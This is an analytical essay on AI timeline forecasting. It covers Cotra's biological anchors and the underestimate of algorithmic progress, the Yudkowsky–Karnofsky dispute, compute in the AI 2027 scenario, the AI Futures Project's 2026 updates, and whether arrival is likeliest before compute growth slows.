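Few forecasters still expect to wait until the 2050s. In 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, traced the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to algorithmic progress. Cotra had started from the 2020 AlexNet study's estimate of 1.7× a year, but lowered it to about 1.3× because she reasoned that researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative model that nobody has built. Epoch AI later estimated 3×. Cotra had also written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

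With smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× she expected. Suppose the threshold is 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and start from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. At a constant 3.6× a year the gap takes 17 years to close, and at 10.7× it takes nine:

9.5 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.56 a year ≈ 17 years (2037)

9.5 orders of magnitude ÷ 1.03 a year ≈ 9 years (2029)

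Using constant rates simplifies Cotra's model, so the first date isn't her median, but the size of the difference is realistic. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, and its median was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

Alexander concludes that the choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a forecaster who keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gets almost the same median. This holds for the median, but the spread of dates still depends on the anchors. No one can yet check the threshold itself, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. The corrected model gives 2030 and other forecasters also expect 2030, but agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement with an event.

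Faster algorithmic progress makes the threshold less important. The seven orders of magnitude between 10²⁸ and 10³⁵ take almost eleven years to cross at 4.5× a year, but less than seven if effective compute grows 10.7× a year. Including algorithmic progress also adds uncertainty, because researchers know its rate much less accurately than the growth rate of compute.

In 2022, Cotra revised her median forecast to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed it partly because she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

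Her most important reason was that she changed the milestone. She had pictured AI that could do almost any remote job, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could help build the rest. AI research also has quick feedback and plenty of code to learn from, and so favours the short-horizon anchor, which requires less compute. The compute requirement therefore fell mostly because the first transformative system had to do less, and only partly because she had learned more about compute.

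### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the whole method is mistaken. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive around the same time. Such supercomputers had been built by 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

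Moravec reasoned that even two tenfold errors would shift his date by only about seven years. Exponential growth likewise limits how far numerical errors can shift today's forecasts, but it doesn't correct for a mistake about what the numbers mean.

Yudkowsky says the arrival of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, knowledge about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power is needed at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can chart the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much is needed, and that alone makes their predictions unreliable.

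He also argues that the brain is a poor guide to what a different design would need. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can always imitate a slower parallel one with the same total amount of computation, but the reverse is often impossible, so some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation may take a chip much less. Brains also use about half a million times as much energy per computation as physics requires at body temperature. Evolution had little time to refine general intelligence, and he sees no reason to think it found an efficient program.

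The objection shows that the requirement could be far below the anchors, but not how far below or when anyone will find the better design, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the anchors are better at setting limits than at picking a year. He had called the method the best available in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and wrote a follow-up for sceptics. Once developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, they can build transformative AI that way or by any cheaper method someone has found by then, so the calculation gives a rough latest date. Cotra made the same point in her report but treated her result as a central estimate, because it also omits delays after the compute becomes affordable, such as the time needed to collect data, test the model and satisfy regulators.

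Yudkowsky answered that even the upper limit holds only if the design can work at all. He suspected that scaling up the GPT architecture with the training methods of 2021 would stop producing worthwhile gains not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that architecture would be a strong candidate for transformative AI. His view has held up better so far, since models descended from GPT-3 now do original mathematics, although reinforcement learning and other new methods account for much of the improvement.

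Astral Codex Ten judges the dispute similarly. Yudkowsky thought a new paradigm might replace deep learning, and none has, but his expectation that AI would come well before 2050 looks better than Cotra's original median.

Karnofsky's reading keeps the anchors useful, but only as an upper limit. They can support the claim that a lack of compute is unlikely to hold AI back after some year, but not an estimate of the chance of arrival before then. That year also depends on how fast compute grows. Without algorithmic progress, a run of 10³⁶ FLOP would come 14 years after Grok 4 if compute grows 4.5× a year, and more than 60 years after it at 1.4×.

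### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Even a perfect estimate of the compute behind human intelligence would not establish how much superintelligence needs. The anchors work because humans exist, so we know that a brain, a childhood and an evolutionary history were each enough to produce human intelligence. No animal outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything, so there is no similar example from which to estimate the compute for superintelligence.

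A forecaster could start with the compute needed for human-level AI and add a margin for superintelligence. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, superintelligence would come 18 months after human-level AI if it needs ten times as much compute, and 4.6 years after if it needs a thousand times as much. Nobody has evidence for either multiple, and scaling laws can't provide any because they predict only loss.

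The margin could also be close to zero. A company with human-level AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of them at many times human speed to look for better algorithms. Most of the compute would go into running the models and their experiments, and the next training run might need no more FLOP than the last.

Cotra's milestone is even further from superintelligence. She thought it quite possible that many specialised systems would together transform the economy, as many separate inventions did in the Industrial Revolution, without anyone training a single brain-sized model. Her 2052 date was not for superintelligence, and forecasters who quote it as one misrepresent it.

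### Compute in the AI 2027 scenario

Recent forecasts treat superintelligence as the result of automated research. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which a fictional American company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the hardware used in the scenario.

He expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. More efficient chips would contribute 1.35× and higher production 1.65×. The leading company's share of that stock would also grow 1.5× a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4×. That is slower than the four-to-five-fold rate, and it includes all of the company's computing, even what it uses to serve customers.

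The scenario's largest training run before 2027 uses 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. After that, the company starts no more large pretraining runs. It adds about 10²⁸ FLOP of training in each of two later stages, and the share of its compute used for training falls from 40% to 20%. The share used for research experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% by the end of 2027. Superintelligence arrives after roughly 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training in total, which is far below Cotra's brain-sized anchors.

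The last column of the table multiplies each quarter by Dean's estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

| Quarter of 2027 | Company's compute | Stage of AI | Research speed | Years of research at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 million H100e | Superhuman coder | 4× | 1 |
| Second | 9 million H100e | Superhuman coder | 10× | 2.5 |
| Third | 12 million H100e | Superhuman AI researcher | 50× | 12.5 |
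| Fourth | 15 million H100e | Superintelligence | 2,000× | 500 |

During the year, the company's compute roughly doubles, while its research becomes 500 times as fast. Its best model improves from the level of an average human researcher to far beyond any human, even as it shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion.

A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible, summarises the reasoning behind its dates. Once AI can do all the engineering in AI research, people working without its help would need about five more years to automate the research itself. At the speeds in the table, the first half of 2027 covers three and a half years of that work, and the rest takes about 11 days at the third quarter's speed. With the same chips but no speed-ups, the work would take until the end of 2031.

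Dean calls the projections of chip production and ownership informed, but says the division of the company's compute is a best guess.

The informed part has held up well. He projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates imply about 16 million. The scenario's training runs have held up less well. One run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP ends in February 2026, and it is eight times the size of the largest run publicly known today.

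### The AI Futures Project's forecasts of 2026

If compute set the pace of AI progress, a shortfall in training runs should have left progress behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2026 the project did judge that progress was 70–90% as fast as predicted. But three months later it concluded that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

The reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their previous model gave this speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

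The update forecasts when two milestones will arrive, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is superintelligence as defined at the start. All the forecasters now think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027. Previously Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters give the second milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

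| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
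| Keep only the simulations in the project's main model that match the 1.7× | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts from an independent estimate of the FLOP that superintelligence needs. The project's main model includes an effective compute threshold, but the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that the forecasters set it using a chosen sign that AI can take over coding, such as a certain time horizon, level of revenue or speed-up of programmers. The threshold is therefore not independent evidence of how much compute is needed.

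Their favourite sign in August was the speed-up of programmers. The simple version assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of 2× at the time, a doubling every five months, and 20× for an Automated Coder:

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

Here the wait depends much more on the starting speed-up than on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20× to 32×, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. If programmers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April, the wait would be 13 months. If they were only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would be 44 months.

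Forecasts of this kind can change quickly. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August he moved it to November 2027. No training run larger than Grok 4's became public in those months. He revised the forecast because of what AI could do and how much it helped researchers.

The November forecast deserves serious attention, but the agreement among its methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use data from Anthropic. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2×, and most of the new evidence for 2027 would disappear. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors. The model assigned a probability of less than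 4% to what METR then reported, so either the model needs fixing or METR's figure is too high. They had not settled on an explanation.

Cotra's anchors neither support nor contradict a date of 2027. If training compute grows 4.5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2027 would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If algorithms have improved 3× to 6× a year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would take between 10³² and 10³⁴ FLOP. That is in the middle of her range for brain-sized networks, but the range covers six orders of magnitude, so most dates in the next decade would also fit.

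### Whether arrival is likeliest before a slowdown

There is an argument that compute growth is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, even if the compute threshold is unknown. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, the chance of crossing it in a given year depends on how much of the range developers cover that year. They cover more when compute grows quickly, so the chance of arrival is concentrated in the years before growth slows.

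Sevilla's rough distribution for the compute superintelligence would need is flat across the orders of magnitude from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ FLOP, so each has a 10% chance. Growth of 4.5× a year covers 0.65 orders of magnitude, which gives a 6.5% chance per year of reaching the required amount. At 1.4× a year, the rate that cheaper chips alone would sustain, the chance falls to 1.5%.

*Slowdown After 2028* concludes that if AI hasn't reached the crucial capabilities by the time spending levels off, around 2030, reaching them could take decades.

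Cotra's 2022 probabilities for transformative AI have the same shape, rising by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by only 1 point a year in the following decade. She explained that a spending boom can't last if it doesn't produce transformative AI. Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder was even more lopsided, with a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070.

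Suppose the largest training run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 without producing superintelligence. How far this pushes back the expected date depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Under the flat distribution, half of the remaining probability lies within the next 3.5 orders of magnitude of compute. The table shows how long developers would take to cover that range if algorithmic improvements after 2030 count as additional compute.

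| Growth after 2030 | Effective compute | New median date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.5× a year, algorithms 3× | 13.5× a year | Early 2034 |
| Compute 1.4×, algorithms still 3× | 4.2× a year | Mid-2036 |
| Compute 1.4×, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.8× a year | Late 2044 |
| Compute 1.4×, no algorithmic progress | 1.4× a year | End of 2054 |

Superintelligence would be delayed by decades only if algorithmic progress slowed sharply along with growth in compute. That is much less likely if AI now does a growing share of the research.

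The original 2025 argument also allowed that reinforcement learning might only draw out abilities a model already has. In one set of tests, models without this training overtook the trained versions once both had somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts at each problem. If that limit had held everywhere, progress would have depended on ever larger pretraining runs. The gains of the past two years make a strict limit hard to believe, though they don't prove that reinforcement learning can keep adding abilities indefinitely.

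The drop in probability is sharp only if the forecaster knows when growth will slow. Averaging over different dates for the slowdown spreads the chance of arrival more evenly. A commenter on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* expects the very large training systems mainly between 2030 and 2035, because supply chains need years of steady investment first, and so keeps a median of 2032 or 2033 for human-level AI.

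A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thinks AI progress would also lag behind compute, because developers need time to learn to use large systems well. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter thinks AI progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. On that view, 2030 is too early to conclude that a forecast was wrong.

The reason a forecast missed would also matter. If developers train ever larger models until 2030 and superintelligence doesn't appear, the compute threshold must be higher than the levels they reached, which implies a later date. If governments or companies restrict training, those levels remain untested. Superintelligence could then come soon after the restrictions end, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving.
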